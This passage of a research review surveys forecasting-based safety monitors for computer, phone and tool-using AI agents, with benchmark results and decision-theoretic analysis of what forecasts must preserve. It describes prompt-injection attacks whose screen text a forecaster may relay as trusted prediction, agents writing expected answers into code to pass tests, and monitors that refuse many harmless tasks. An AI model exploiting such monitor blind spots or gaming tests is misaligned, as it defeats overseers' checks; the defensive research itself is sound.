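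Gu and colleagues' system, WebDreamer, works similarly but can use a general language model without further training. The model describes the effect of each candidate action, then scores the result as 1 if it would complete the task, 0.5 if it is on track and 0 if it is wrong. With GPT-4o making the forecasts, the agent completed 23.6% of tasks on the VisualWebArena benchmark, compared with 17.6% without forecasts. An agent that explored by clicking through the site and then backtracking completed 26.2%, but it took four to five times as long and needed a website the researchers could reset. On 100 tasks on real websites, where resetting is impossible, WebDreamer raised the success rate from 26% to 37%.

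A safety monitor has to compare the forecast with a safety rule as well as with the user's goal, so it cannot reuse these scores unchanged. If an agent could finish a task fastest by sending a confidential file to the wrong person, WebDreamer might score that action as "on track".

### Predicting the meaning without the picture

Yu and colleagues use a short derivation to explain why SeerGuard predicts words. Let $o_t$ be the current screen, $a_t$ the action, and $z$ the meaning of the change, such as "the phone now accepts unverified apps". Predicting the next screen then takes two steps:

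$$p(o_{t+1}\mid o_t,a_t)=\sum_{z}p(o_{t+1}\mid z,o_t)\,p(z\mid o_t,a_t)$$

The last factor predicts what the action will do. The factor before it is a renderer, which works out what the screen will look like once the action has done it. SeerGuard replaces the renderer with a step that puts the meaning into words. With $d$ for the written description, the formula becomes:

$$p(d\mid o_t,a_t)=\sum_{z}p(d\mid z)\,p(z\mid o_t,a_t)$$

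In practice, $z$ corresponds to activity inside a vision-language model, which writes the description directly without computing $z$ separately. Yu and colleagues argue that rendering takes a lot of compute and that safety rarely needs it, because an action's danger usually comes from what the action does. This is convincing for payments, permissions and deleted files, but less so when the danger lies in the layout, such as when a pop-up has moved a "Cancel" button under the agent's next tap.

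The second formula also omits the current screen from the final step, so the description depends only on the change. It could therefore leave out a hazard that is already on the screen and stays there. To compensate, SeerGuard prompts the model to describe the current screen, including anything relevant to safety, before predicting the consequence.

### How SafePred turns policies into forecasts

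SafePred's world model is a general language model with a long prompt. For each proposed action, it receives the user's task, a text list of what is on the screen, the agent's plan, up to seven recent steps and the safety policies. Chen and colleagues merge duplicate policies and add a general rule that every action should serve the user's goal.

The model then writes a short-term description of the next screen and a long-term description of whether the action makes progress, creates an irreversible obstacle, or leads away from the goal. It does not describe the screens in between because Chen and colleagues consider step-by-step forecasts unreliable when a website may change or an attacker may intervene at any point.

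In one example, the user wants a script that makes a folder read-only, and the agent proposes to save the script and run it with administrator rights. The short-term forecast is that the computer will ask for a password and the agent will type the word "password". The long-term forecast is that the login will probably fail, which would block the task. Another predicted risk is that the guessed password could end up in a log. The model classifies the action as a violation of the policy against arbitrary decisions and gives it a risk score of 0.8, above the limit of 0.7. SafePred blocks the action and returns guidance to leave the password to the user. On its next attempt, the agent stops at the password prompt and waits.

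In Chen and colleagues' examples, every blocked action scores 0.8, whether the forecast breaks one policy or two, and every approved action scores 0, so the score works much like a yes-or-no answer. One blocked action is a click on "Edit bookmark" by an agent that has already tried it several times, which wastes time but harms nobody. SafePred therefore treats getting stuck as a risk, which helps explain why it improves task completion as well as safety.

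### What SafePred's results show

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks that tempt agents to misbehave or expose them to prompt injection, and on WASP, which tests prompt injection on websites. The agent used GPT-4o, and SafePred used Qwen3-Max. Compliance is the share of tasks in which a language model judged that the agent followed the safety policies.

| Guard | OS-Harm compliance | OS-Harm tasks completed | WASP compliance | WASP tasks completed |
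|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety prompt | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| Safety policies in the prompt | 92.0% | 17.0% | 89.3% | 61.9% |
| HarmonyGuard (reactive) | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred came first in every column and is the only guard here that greatly improved task completion on both benchmarks. Its safety gains are smaller over HarmonyGuard than over an unguarded agent. The percentages are consistent with 100 OS-Harm tasks and 84 WASP tasks, which would make SafePred's lead six tasks on OS-Harm and four on WASP.

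The evidence that SafePred predicts delayed harm is even weaker. Chen and colleagues selected 44 OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, such as code that passes its tests only because the agent has written the expected answers into it. The agent complied in 41 of them both without a guard and with HarmonyGuard. With SafePred it complied in all 44, but in only 41 when the long-term description was removed. A working long-term forecast would produce this pattern, but the difference is only three tasks. With the general safety prompt, the agent also complied in all 44 tasks but completed only one.

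In another test, the guards only labelled individual steps of recorded WASP runs as safe or unsafe. SafePred labelled 90.6% correctly, against 89.5% for HarmonyGuard and 89.4% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a reactive safety model from OpenAI. The OpenAI model wrongly flagged 2.5% of safe steps, compared with 4.5% for SafePred. Forecasting therefore gave SafePred hardly any advantage in recognising unsafe steps. Its much larger lead in completed tasks probably comes from the advice and revised plans that the agent receives after a block.

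Tasks took an average of 233 seconds with SafePred, compared with 79 seconds without a guard. HarmonyGuard took about as long as SafePred, at 235 seconds, so most of the delay comes from consulting a large language model at every step rather than from forecasting.

Chen and colleagues also trained a smaller model, SafePred-8B, to imitate the forecasts of larger models. It reached 94% compliance on OS-Harm, but its 1,575 training and validation examples also came from OS-Harm. The score shows that a small model can learn to forecast for these tasks, but it doesn't show whether the model can forecast for new ones. Transfer is a concern for this approach because SafePred did poorly on unfamiliar benchmarks in DreamGuard's tests.

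### Teaching a phone monitor what is dangerous

Yu and colleagues trained SeerGuard's world model on about 148,000 examples, starting from Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters. About 59,000 examples are general safety questions in text, such as requests for help with violence. Another 33,000 show phone screens with an action, its consequence and a safety label, and 8,000 describe such situations in words alone. The remaining 48,000 are yes-or-no questions about the next screen.

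A monitor that forecasts in words can learn from text alone, which helps because recordings of dangerous phone use are scarce, while written examples of dangerous requests are not. Nearly half of the training data Yu and colleagues used contains no screens. When they left out the general safety text, their model's F1 score for detecting risky phone sessions fell from 0.711 to 0.667. They replaced that text mostly with harmless phone examples, though, so part of the drop may come from training on fewer dangerous cases.

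SeerGuard screens the user's instruction, then checks each action. The second check matters most because only 14 of the 150 high-risk phone tasks in MobileSafetyBench have openly dangerous instructions. The other instructions, such as a request to read the latest post in a note-taking app, sound harmless and become dangerous only because of what the agent finds on the screen.

The main measure is a risk-cost score, where lower is better:

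$$\text{RCS}_\alpha=\alpha\cdot HC+(1-\alpha)\cdot LR$$

The score is $\alpha HC + (1 - \alpha) LR$, where $HC$ is the share of high-risk tasks that the agent completes, $LR$ is the share of low-risk tasks that it refuses, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily the first error counts relative to the second. Yu and colleagues report the score for several values of $\alpha$, which is enough to calculate both rates. For the Qwen3-VL agent with SeerGuard, $HC$ is about 0.127 and $LR$ is about 0.17. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the score is 0.135 (approximately 0.8 × 0.127 + 0.2 × 0.17), down from 0.347 without a guard.

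The same calculation for all three agents shows what the improvement costs.

| Agent | High-risk tasks completed, without → with SeerGuard | Low-risk tasks refused, without → with SeerGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 43% → 13% | 0% → 17% |
| GPT-5.1 | 37% → 13% | 1% → 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% → 16% | 0% → 26% |

SeerGuard prevented about two-thirds of the dangerous completions, but it also made the agents refuse between a sixth and a quarter of harmless tasks. Someone who lets an agent handle a bank account might accept that many refusals, while someone who uses an agent to set alarms would probably switch the monitor off.

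The check takes about 1.65 seconds per step, a minor delay for an agent that already needs several minutes per task. Average task time fell slightly, from 3.49 minutes to 3.35, because SeerGuard ended some tasks early.

### A better forecaster can be a worse judge

SeerGuard's world model correctly answered 76.2% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen. People scored 83.2%, GPT-5.1 scored 72.7%, and the original Qwen3-VL-8B scored 70.2%. The model was trained on the same kind of question, so its lead over GPT-5.1 may not carry over to other forecasts. It also got nearly a quarter of the answers wrong on a test where guessing would get half right.

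The most informative comparison is with MobileWorld, which other researchers trained from the same Qwen3-VL-8B to predict phone screens, without any safety training. It predicted screens slightly better than the original model, with 71.4% of answers correct, but did worse when Yu and colleagues asked both models to tell 102 unsafe phone sessions from 102 safe ones.

| Model | Correct answers about the next screen | Unsafe sessions caught | F1 for unsafe sessions |
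|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no further training | 70.2% | 63.7% | 0.667 |
| MobileWorld, trained to predict | 71.4% | 51.0% | 0.594 |
| SeerGuard, trained to predict and judge | 76.2% | 79.4% | 0.723 |

Training a model to predict evidently doesn't teach it which outcomes are dangerous, and may even weaken the judgement it had. The size of the effect is uncertain because MobileWorld's forecasts were only slightly better than the original model's. The models also judged complete recordings, so the test measured their ability to recognise danger rather than foresee it. Even so, developers have reason not to assume that a more accurate world model will make a safer monitor.

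### Training the forecast to help the judge

Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, train a single language model both to forecast and to judge, and let its performance as a judge shape its forecasts. In one of their examples, an agent sets up lighting software that depends on a particular graphics driver. Later, to train a machine-learning model, it plans to install a newer driver that would break the lighting software. The update looks harmless by itself, so the monitor can foresee the problem only by connecting these distant steps.

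The model first reads the instruction and the steps so far, then writes three to six sentences about what the agent will probably do next and what will happen. It must name the tools, the content and the recipients, but not say whether any of this is dangerous. It then reads this forecast and labels the run "safe", "potentially unsafe" or "unsafe". Only the "unsafe" label blocks the action.

During training, the model writes eight forecasts for each situation and makes eight judgements from each forecast. Forecast $S_k$ earns the reward

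$$r_k=(1-\lambda)\,\text{Sim}(S_k,s)+\lambda\,u_k$$

Here $\text{Sim}$ measures how well the forecast agrees with $s$, a summary of what happened next, and $u_k$ is the average reward of the judgements based on the forecast. Xiong and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5. Suppose one forecast agrees closely with what happened but leaves out who will receive an email, so it scores 0.8 for similarity and 0.4 for usefulness. Its reward is 0.6. A rougher forecast that includes the recipient might score 0.6 and 0.9, for a reward of 0.75, so the model would learn to include the recipient.

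The finished monitor, Vanguard, has 8 billion parameters. Xiong and colleagues tested variants of it on three benchmarks with an agent based on Qwen3-32B. The table shows the average share of attacks or risky tasks that ended in harm and the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks that the agent completed.

| Version | Ended in harm | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 43.2% | 68.0% |
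| Vanguard | 7.2% | 68.0% |
| Trained without forecasting | 14.9% | 52.6% |
| Forecast removed at run time | 12.3% | 55.7% |
| Forecasts rewarded only for accuracy | 14.5% | 35.1% |
| Forecasts rewarded only for usefulness | 12.9% | 39.2% |
| Forecasting and judging trained separately | 25.4% | 63.9% |
| Given a summary of the real future | 5.2% | 68.0% |

Most of the protection comes from training the judge, since the version without forecasting cut the harm rate from 43.2% to 14.9%. Forecasting roughly halved the remaining harm rate and, just as importantly, made the monitor block fewer harmless tasks. DreamGuard's latent forecast had a similar effect on false alarms. The last row also suggests that better forecasts alone would help little, because a judge given the real future still had a harm rate of 5.2%.

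Neither accuracy nor usefulness was enough by itself. Optimising a forecaster only for accuracy doesn't favour the details that matter for safety, and optimising it only to help the judge doesn't keep its forecasts truthful. This supports Lin and colleagues' objection to separating the forecast from the judgement, but it also shows that the solution doesn't require a latent space.

Xiong and colleagues trained each version only once, so small differences between rows may be due to chance. They also measured performance on harmless tasks only on AgentDojo, so a monitor that blocked everything would have had a perfect score on the other benchmarks.

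### Taking away the dangerous tool

A monitor can also use its forecast to decide what the agent may do next. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for agents that get their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to software. When the agent calls a tool, the monitor predicts the text the tool will return and classifies the resulting state as safe, critical or unsafe. If the state is unsafe, the monitor blocks the call. If it is critical, meaning that harm is close but still avoidable, the monitor allows the call but hides the tools that could cause the harm.

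In one example, the agent creates a cryptocurrency account. The forecast shows that the reply will contain the account's private key, which anyone could use to take the money. Creating the account is part of the task, so SafeMCP allows it but removes the email tool from the agent's options for the next step. A monitor that could only allow or block actions would have to stop the task or rely on catching an email that leaks the key later.

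With GPT-4o as the agent, SafeMCP raised the safety score on ToolEmu, a benchmark of simulated tools, from 0.42 to 0.99, while the score for useful work fell from 0.25 to 0.22. SafeMCP had trained on tools from this benchmark. On Agent-SafetyBench, which was new to it, the safety score rose from 31.2% to 77.6%, compared with 42.8% for Llama Guard. Wang and colleagues don't report how much useful work the agent did on this second benchmark.

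Leaving out the training stage in which the model learns to predict tool outputs and future unsafe steps lowered the ToolEmu safety score from 0.98 to 0.80 with the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the agent. This comparison was meant to test the value of learning how the tools behave, but the stage teaches both skills at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop comes from worse forecasts.

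### How forecasts in words go wrong

The simplest way for a description to fail is to leave out something the monitor needs. "The payment page opens" may be true, but a monitor can't use it to enforce a $200 limit because it doesn't include the amount. A description's contents depend on what its designers asked for. WMA's descriptions highlight changes that matter to the task, which may not be the ones that matter for safety. SafePred specifically prompts for details about permissions, exposed data and external links, and JANUS prompts for the content and recipients of messages. As with structured forecasts, somebody has to think of the important details in advance, though the model can still mention something the prompt doesn't list.

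A forecast can also be detailed and false. In one of SafeMCP's failures, the user wanted to email a building's door-access history to a property manager called Jason. When the agent searched for that name, SafeMCP predicted that the search would return two distinguishable records, so it rated the next state safe and left the email tool available. The search actually returned several similar entries for Jason with ambiguous addresses. SafeMCP blocked the email at the following step, once it had the real results.

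The model could not have worked out by reasoning how many Jasons were in the database. A careful forecast would have been "The search may return several people", but SafeMCP has to predict a specific reply, and training on real replies rewards it for producing something that looks like one. A monitor with access to the database could have run the search itself, since searching doesn't change the data. JANUS takes a simpler precaution by warning the judge that the forecast may be incomplete or wrong and telling it to check the forecast against what has already happened. This catches forecasts that contradict earlier events, but not plausible guesses about something nobody has seen yet.

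Other errors make the monitor too cautious. Agents often have to open menus and try settings to find what they need, and a language model can usually describe some way for this to end badly. Chen and colleagues found that smaller models without special training often classified reasonable exploration as high-risk. SafePred then gives the agent a warning and a new plan for a problem that doesn't exist, while SeerGuard ends the task, which may account for many of the harmless tasks it refused. Relying more heavily on forecasts is therefore not necessarily safer or more useful, and Zhao and colleagues found that it did not steadily improve safety.

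The last problem is that the forecaster reads the same screen as the agent, including any text an attacker has put there. If a page describes a dangerous button as harmless, the forecaster may repeat that claim as a prediction, and the judge then receives the attacker's words from a trusted source. A program that reads stored permissions doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't interpret the page.

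Language forecasters resist some of these attacks. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, a post in a note-taking app contained an instruction to buy shares. The original Qwen3-VL approved opening the trading app, whereas SeerGuard recognised that the instruction had not come from the user and refused. Chen and colleagues report the opposite error in SafePred, which sometimes fails to tell harmless text on the screen from a genuine threat, even though its prompt states that hostile text counts as a violation only if the agent acts on it. An attacker who can't get a harmful action approved might therefore still stop the agent from working.

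## Whether the forecast keeps the facts that safety depends on

Every forecast leaves out some facts, which is dangerous when the monitor needs them to distinguish a safe situation from an unsafe one. In the 1990s, planning researchers defined which facts a simplified model can safely drop, and their definition needs only small changes to fit a safety check.

### When two situations can share a forecast

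An abstraction sorts states into classes and treats all the states in a class as one. It is sufficient for a safety check if any two states in the same class meet two conditions:

- They have the same safety label, so either both are in the failure set or neither is.
- Every action leads from both of them to the same classes, with the same probabilities.

Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, describe an algorithm that finds the simplest abstraction of this kind. It starts from the distinctions the designer cares about, in this case failure or no failure. It then splits any class in which an action has different consequences for different members, and repeats until no such class remains. They prove that the result is the unique coarsest partition that keeps the original distinctions and meets the condition on actions.

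Suppose the onboarding folder is either private or shared with the new engineer, and either contains the pay guidance or doesn't. Only the shared folder with the guidance is a failure, so the algorithm puts it in one class and the other three situations in another. Sharing the private folder would cause a failure only if it contains the guidance, so the algorithm then gives the private folder with the guidance its own class. If the assistant can only share and unshare the folder, the algorithm stops here, and a forecast doesn't need to state whether a folder without the guidance is shared. But if the assistant can also move the guidance into the folder, doing so causes a leak only if the folder is shared, so the algorithm must also separate the shared and private folders without the guidance. The facts a forecast needs therefore depend on what the agent can do as well as on the safety rule.

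*Equivalence notions and model minimization in Markov decision processes* (Givan, Dean and Greig, 2003) developed the general theory, in which a bisimulation is a relation between states that behave alike. Bisimilar states normally also have to give the same reward for each action, so that the best plan in the simplified model is also the best plan in the full one. A monitor can ignore this requirement, which is why Jansen and colleagues could delete the rewards Pac-Man had already collected without changing the calculated risk.

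*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) traces bisimulation to lumpability, the condition under which merging states of a Markov chain produces another Markov chain. SafetyDrift's pooled risk levels did not meet this condition, because agents at the same level had different likely outcomes depending on the type of task.

States that a forecast groups together need matching consequences mainly when a monitor uses that forecast as the starting point for the next. A monitor that already knows the set of unsafe states can look just one step ahead, so its forecast only has to preserve whether the next state is in that set. Walsh, Li and Littman's *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* describes a similar difference in planning. It summarises five types of abstraction that the same researchers defined in 2006, ranging from bisimulation, which keeps the full one-step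 model, to a type that keeps only the best action in each state. Planning in the simplified model gives an optimal policy for every type except the last. In the paper's example, keeping only the best action required just one of four state variables, but planning with that variable alone gave a worse policy. Likewise, a record of which actions are safe now is enough to make the current decision, but not to work out what will be safe later.

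The necessary detail also depends on how much the monitor approves at once. Huang, Freed and Choset (2026), in *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models*, study planners that choose among skills, such as driving to the next intersection. They prove that chaining skills never requires a more detailed state and may allow a simpler one, because the skill itself handles details like the current lane. A monitor that approved whole skills could therefore use coarser forecasts. However, their definition compares the expected reward of a skill, which doesn't show how bad rare outcomes are. A route that always loses 1 point and a route that loses 100 points once in a hundred trips have the same expected reward. If the 100 points stand for hitting a pedestrian, the safety label has to record the collision separately.

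### What a vague sentence costs

Suppose the monitor's forecast is "The folder is now shared." This is true whether the assistant has added one colleague or opened the folder to anyone with the link. If 2% of the actions that lead to this forecast are unsafe, a monitor that sees only the sentence can either allow every action, including the unsafe 2%, or block every action and stop 49 safe ones for each unsafe one. Better training cannot help the monitor tell the two cases apart, because it receives the same input in both.

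Choosing at random doesn't help either. Let $p$ be the share of unsafe cases in the class, and suppose the monitor blocks with probability $q$. Its error rate is

$$(1-q)\,p+q\,(1-p)$$

This is a straight line in $q$, so its lowest point is at one of the ends, where the monitor always allows or always blocks. The error rate is therefore at least $\min(p,1-p)$. For a forecast that sorts cases into several classes $c$, the lowest possible error rate is the weighted sum

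$$\sum_c P(c)\,\min(p_c,\,1-p_c)$$

For the folder, the minimum error rate is 2%, but the monitor that achieves it allows every action and so catches no unsafe ones. If a missed leak is $M$ times as bad as a needless block, blocking is the better choice when $pM > 1-p$, which at $p = 2\%$ means when $M$ is above 49. Publishing a company's pay guidance could easily be that much worse than refusing one request. A monitor limited to the vague sentence would then have to refuse all sharing, making the assistant useless for this task.

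Some monitors, including Sentinel, can also ask the user. This helps if the user knows the missing fact or can look it up. But if the question is only "Share this folder?", the user may have no more information than the monitor did.

*Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (Li and Shen, 2026) generalises this calculation to any finite set of options and losses. For each possible input, the best rule picks the option with the lowest average loss across the states that produce it. The information gap is the amount by which this rule's loss exceeds the lowest loss achievable with full information.

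The researchers measured the information gap for a controller that decides whether a small language model, SmolLM2, should help with a request, ask for clarification or refuse. The controller's inputs were the policy that applied and two on/off features taken from the model's internal activity. Two people rated the responses, and the researchers converted the ratings into losses between 0 and 1. On 96 situations from policy areas not used to select the features, the gap was 0.117 with one pair of features and 0.108 with another. On an earlier set of 80 situations, both gaps were about 0.035.

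In one pair of situations, the policy and both features were identical. One user wanted an acknowledgment, an accessible meeting and a referral, and the best response was to help. The other wanted fabricated supporting documents, and the best response was to refuse. A controller that could distinguish the two situations would have an average loss of 0.05. If it had to respond the same way to both, its best choice would be to refuse, with a loss of 0.3125. Li and Shen chose this pair after seeing the data, so the example illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common the problem is.

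They also separate missing information from two faults that a developer can fix without changing the input. With 16 features from another model, Qwen2.5, the trained controller's loss was about 0.13 higher than the minimum possible with full information. Missing information accounted for 0.060 of this, an overly simple decision rule for 0.047, and imperfect fitting for 0.022. A better controller could therefore have removed about half of the excess loss, but removing the rest would have required different features.

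The calculation is harder to use with latent forecasts. Two long vectors almost never match exactly, so a flexible enough classifier can memorise the right answer for every vector in a test. The measured gap would then be zero, even if the vectors for safe and unsafe states were too close together for any classifier to separate in new cases.

### Forecasts trained to predict reward

Some world models deliberately keep less than bisimulation requires. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a model with limited capacity should keep only what helps an agent estimate the value of its options. Planning algorithms improve an estimate $v$ of how good each state is by applying the Bellman update:

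$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[r(s,A)+\gamma\,v(S')\right]$$

Here $A$ is the action that policy $\pi$ chooses in state $s$, $r$ is the reward, $S'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount. Two models are value equivalent if they give the same updates for chosen sets of policies and functions $v$. Grimm and colleagues argue that value equivalence underlies the success of systems such as MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program.

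The reward may not depend on the danger a safety monitor needs to detect. Suppose the office assistant earns 1 point when the new engineer can open the handbook. Adding the engineer by name and creating a public link both earn the point. A model that predicts only "the engineer has access" can therefore be value equivalent for this task, but the monitor can't tell from its prediction whether strangers have access too. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, points out that a robot's state representation may be good enough for predicting reward but leave out contact, occupied space or a person's intentions. It describes two methods, RePo and PIGDreamer, as promising steps towards representations that keep such facts, but says neither provides a general certificate that a representation is sufficient for safety.

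The definition also suggests a remedy, because the designer chooses the functions $v$. If one of them measures danger, such as the value function that Nakamura and colleagues use, an equivalent model must correctly predict the expected danger of the next state. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and functions shrinks the set of acceptable models until only a perfect model of the environment remains. In practice, a designer would add a few functions for known hazards. The resulting model would suit those hazards but might have dropped the facts needed to enforce a rule the organisation adopted later.

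### Hot wax and a colour camera

Even a model trained to reconstruct everything in its images can lack a fact that safety depends on. Kim and colleagues tested this with heat, which a colour camera shows poorly and an infrared camera shows well. They trained latent world models either on colour images alone or on both colour and infrared images, then built a latent safety filter on each model.

In the simulated test, a small vehicle could warm up on a round hot plate but would burn if it stayed too long. The infrared image showed its heat at every moment, but the colour image did not show a burn until the vehicle had left the plate. Both models learned from 4,000 recordings of random driving.

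When the vehicle started on the plate, cool and stationary, the filter with both cameras accelerated and steered it off in time. The filter with only colour images kept it on the plate. An image of a burnt vehicle could appear only if the vehicle left, so the learned policy avoided that image by letting the vehicle stay and burn.

The physical test used a robot arm holding a pan of wax over a hot plate. The researchers recorded 180 runs in which a person moved the arm up and down. They labelled a moment as a failure when the average brightness of the wax in the infrared image rose above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The robot had to lift the pan to prevent overheating.

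Kim and colleagues first measured how much a single observation reveals about the safety label. If $Y$ is the label and $X$ the observation, the normalised mutual information is

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)}=1-\frac{H(Y\mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty. A value of 0 means that the observation leaves the label as uncertain as before, and 1 means that it settles the matter. In the simulation, colour images scored 0.18 and infrared images 0.91. The accuracy of a simple classifier showed a much smaller difference, at 86.4% for colour and 98.2% for infrared. Accuracy can look high whenever one label is much more common, as with the folder.

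They then tested how well the latent state identified the current label after five steps of history, and how well the model predicted the label over the next 16 steps without new observations. The table gives the results for the wax. The last column shows their proposed remedy, a model that receives only colour images but must also reconstruct the infrared images during training. F1 scores treat "safe" as the positive class.

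| Test with hot wax | Colour only | Colour and infrared | Colour input, infrared used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with the label, one observation | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| F1 for the current label | 0.921 | 0.999 | 0.955 |
| F1 for predicted labels, 16 steps | 0.899 | 0.986 | 0.943 |
| Filter lifted the pan | 3 of 20 trials | Consistently | 20 of 20 trials |

The colour-only model had a fairly high F1 score of 0.899, but its filter left the pan on the heat in 17 of 20 trials. False alarms help to explain this. In the 16-step predictions, the colour-only model and the model with both cameras each missed about a fifth of the failures, but the colour-only model also predicted failure in 16% of safe cases, compared with less than 1% for the other. In one recorded example, it wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would lead to overheating. The filter computes its rescue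 manoeuvre from the same predictions, so it learns from such false alarms to avoid the action that would prevent the accident.

The remedy adds no information to a single colour image, as the mutual information of 0.15 confirms. It probably works because the latent state also contains a history of images and actions. If a model has learned from infrared images how wax heats up over the plate and cools when lifted, it can partly infer the temperature from that history. The filter lifted the pan every time, but its timing was unreliable. The filters that relied on colour images intervened at widely varying temperatures and often much too early, whereas the filter with an infrared camera intervened just before the limit.

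Kim and colleagues estimated mutual information by training a linear classifier on the encoder's output, which gives only a lower bound on what the image reveals. Li and Shen point out that such a classifier can fail because it is too simple, even when the information is there. This isn't a concern in the simulation, because the researchers deliberately hid the heat from the colour images. For the real wax, the infrared images scored high with the same kind of classifier, so missing information is the more likely explanation for the colour images' lower score. Still, visible melting might reveal more than a linear classifier can extract.

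For pouring from an opaque bottle, the added sensor was a touch sensor on the gripper. Kim and colleagues set each monitor's threshold from held-out recordings, aiming to accept at most 12% of the action sequences that would cause a spill. With touch, the monitor could let the robot continue until the predicted chance of a spill reached 24%. With only a camera, it had to stop the robot at 2%, because its predictions contained little information about whether the bottle held any rice. This is the same problem as in the folder example. A monitor that can't tell full bottles from empty ones can keep its miss rate low only by stopping many harmless movements.

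### What the sensor missed and what the forecast dropped

A forecast may lack a fact because the sensor never recorded it or because the abstraction discarded it. Suppose an assistant proposes to share 1,000 folders, and 20 of the proposals are unsafe. In 12 of them, the folder would be open to anyone with the link, which the sharing window shows. In the other 8, the folder contains a restricted file, which the screen doesn't show. A monitor that reads only "The folder is now shared" will make at least 20 errors. A forecast that keeps everything on the screen could reduce the errors to 8, and a monitor that also had accurate access records could avoid them all. So 12 of the errors come from the abstraction and 8 from facts the sensor didn't record.

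A more detailed forecast can recover only those 12. The other 8 require different evidence, such as a database, another sensor or a memory of earlier steps. General knowledge that onboarding folders sometimes contain private documents can help a language model estimate how often sharing goes wrong, but it can't replace this evidence, because it doesn't show which of two identical-looking folders contains private documents.

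Image forecasts have the same form as the observation, so they discard little of it, except in cases such as rendered code, where grey boxes replace photographs. Most of the facts they lack are ones the sensor missed.

Structured forecasts, by contrast, can use records that never appear on the screen, which is how Sentinel finds the restricted sheet, but they omit anything for which nobody has defined a variable. People can at least inspect the list of variables, and if the underlying model is a sound over-approximation, merging states causes false alarms rather than missed dangers, as with the cart on the coarse grid.

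Descriptions in words also lose facts mainly through abstraction, but which facts they lose varies from one forecast to the next. If a language model mentioned the public link in 90% of the cases where it mattered, it would still describe about one of the 12 unsafe links with only the vague sentence. The monitor would have no sign that this sentence was less complete than the others.

A latent forecast can lack a safety-relevant fact because the sensor didn't capture it or because the encoder lost it, and developers can't tell which from the vector alone. They can find out by training two classifiers on the same labelled recordings, one on the raw observations and one on the latent vectors. If only the latent classifier does badly, the encoder has probably discarded the fact or stored it in a form the classifier can't use, and training with safety labels may help. If both do badly when the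 recordings are colour images, but a classifier trained on infrared images succeeds, the robot needs an infrared sensor, or at least a model that has learned from infrared data.

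## Accuracy and cost when the levels are tested side by side

Researchers have mostly tested monitors on different benchmarks and with different agents, so the scores don't show which level of abstraction works best. A fair comparison would use the same tasks, training data and judge, and change only the form of the forecast. Studies of phone agents, camera-controlled vehicles and robot arms meet some of these conditions, but none meets all of them.

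### Four formats on the same phone tasks

In May 2026, Xu and colleagues trained world models on one collection of recorded phone use to forecast the next screen in four formats: a description of what changes, a description of the whole screen, rendered HTML code and a diffusion image. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the descriptions and code used as training examples. The models are only roughly matched in size, since the text and code models have 4 or 8 billion parameters and the image generators have 8 or 20 billion.

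The forecasts differed in quality before any agent used them. A language model rated the descriptions of the change at 12.5 out of 15 and the descriptions of the whole screen at 8.1. On a separate 100-point test for images, the rendered pages scored 96.5 for following from the action and 79.1 for having the right elements in the right places. The diffusion images scored 79.2 and 32.2 on the same two measures.

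In the offline test, the agent proposed three actions at each step of a recorded task. The world model predicted the result of each action, and a language model used the predictions to choose one of the three. Step accuracy is the share of steps at which the chosen action matched the recorded one. The table also gives the accuracy without forecasts and the highest possible accuracy, which would come from choosing the recorded action whenever it was proposed.

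| Step accuracy (%) | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One proposal, no forecast | 70.38 | 46.39 | 66.61 |
| Three proposals, no forecast | 70.94 | 50.37 | 66.43 |
| Change in words | 69.49 | 52.84 | 67.27 |
| Whole screen in words | 72.21 | 55.06 | 67.42 |
| Rendered code | 74.71 | 71.63 | 67.59 |
| Diffusion image | 70.52 | 55.15 | 62.05 |
| Best possible choice | 75.22 | 71.63 | 69.55 |

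Rendered code was the best format for all three agents. It gave GPT-5.4 nearly nine-tenths of the possible improvement. Gemini 3 Flash gained the maximum in all three test categories (familiar tasks, new tasks and new apps). This would mean the judge chose the right action every time it was available, which is hard to believe, so the published table may contain an error. Qwen3-VL-8B gained at most one point, partly because it often proposed the same action three times, which left the judge nothing to choose between. Diffusion images made Qwen's results worse because the judge often couldn't read the text in them.

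The online test used AndroidWorld, a set of tasks in live Android apps, with a program that checks whether the agent completed each task. The world models had never trained on these screens. Each agent again proposed three actions, and Gemini 3 Flash scored the predicted results and picked the action to run. The test did not include diffusion images, which take about a minute and a half each to generate. M3A and Mobile-Agent-v3.5 are frameworks for running an agent, and Mobile-Agent-v3.5 adds planning and self-review.

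| Tasks completed (%) | No forecast | Change in words | Whole screen in words | Rendered code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, M3A | 50.57 | 66.59 | 67.89 | 53.44 |
| GPT-5.4, M3A | 56.03 | 63.79 | 60.34 | 58.62 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, M3A | 50.86 | 53.23 | 52.16 | 49.57 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, M3A | 40.08 | 44.61 | 39.01 | 40.95 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Mobile-Agent-v3.5 | 57.18 | 55.17 | 51.94 | 51.07 |

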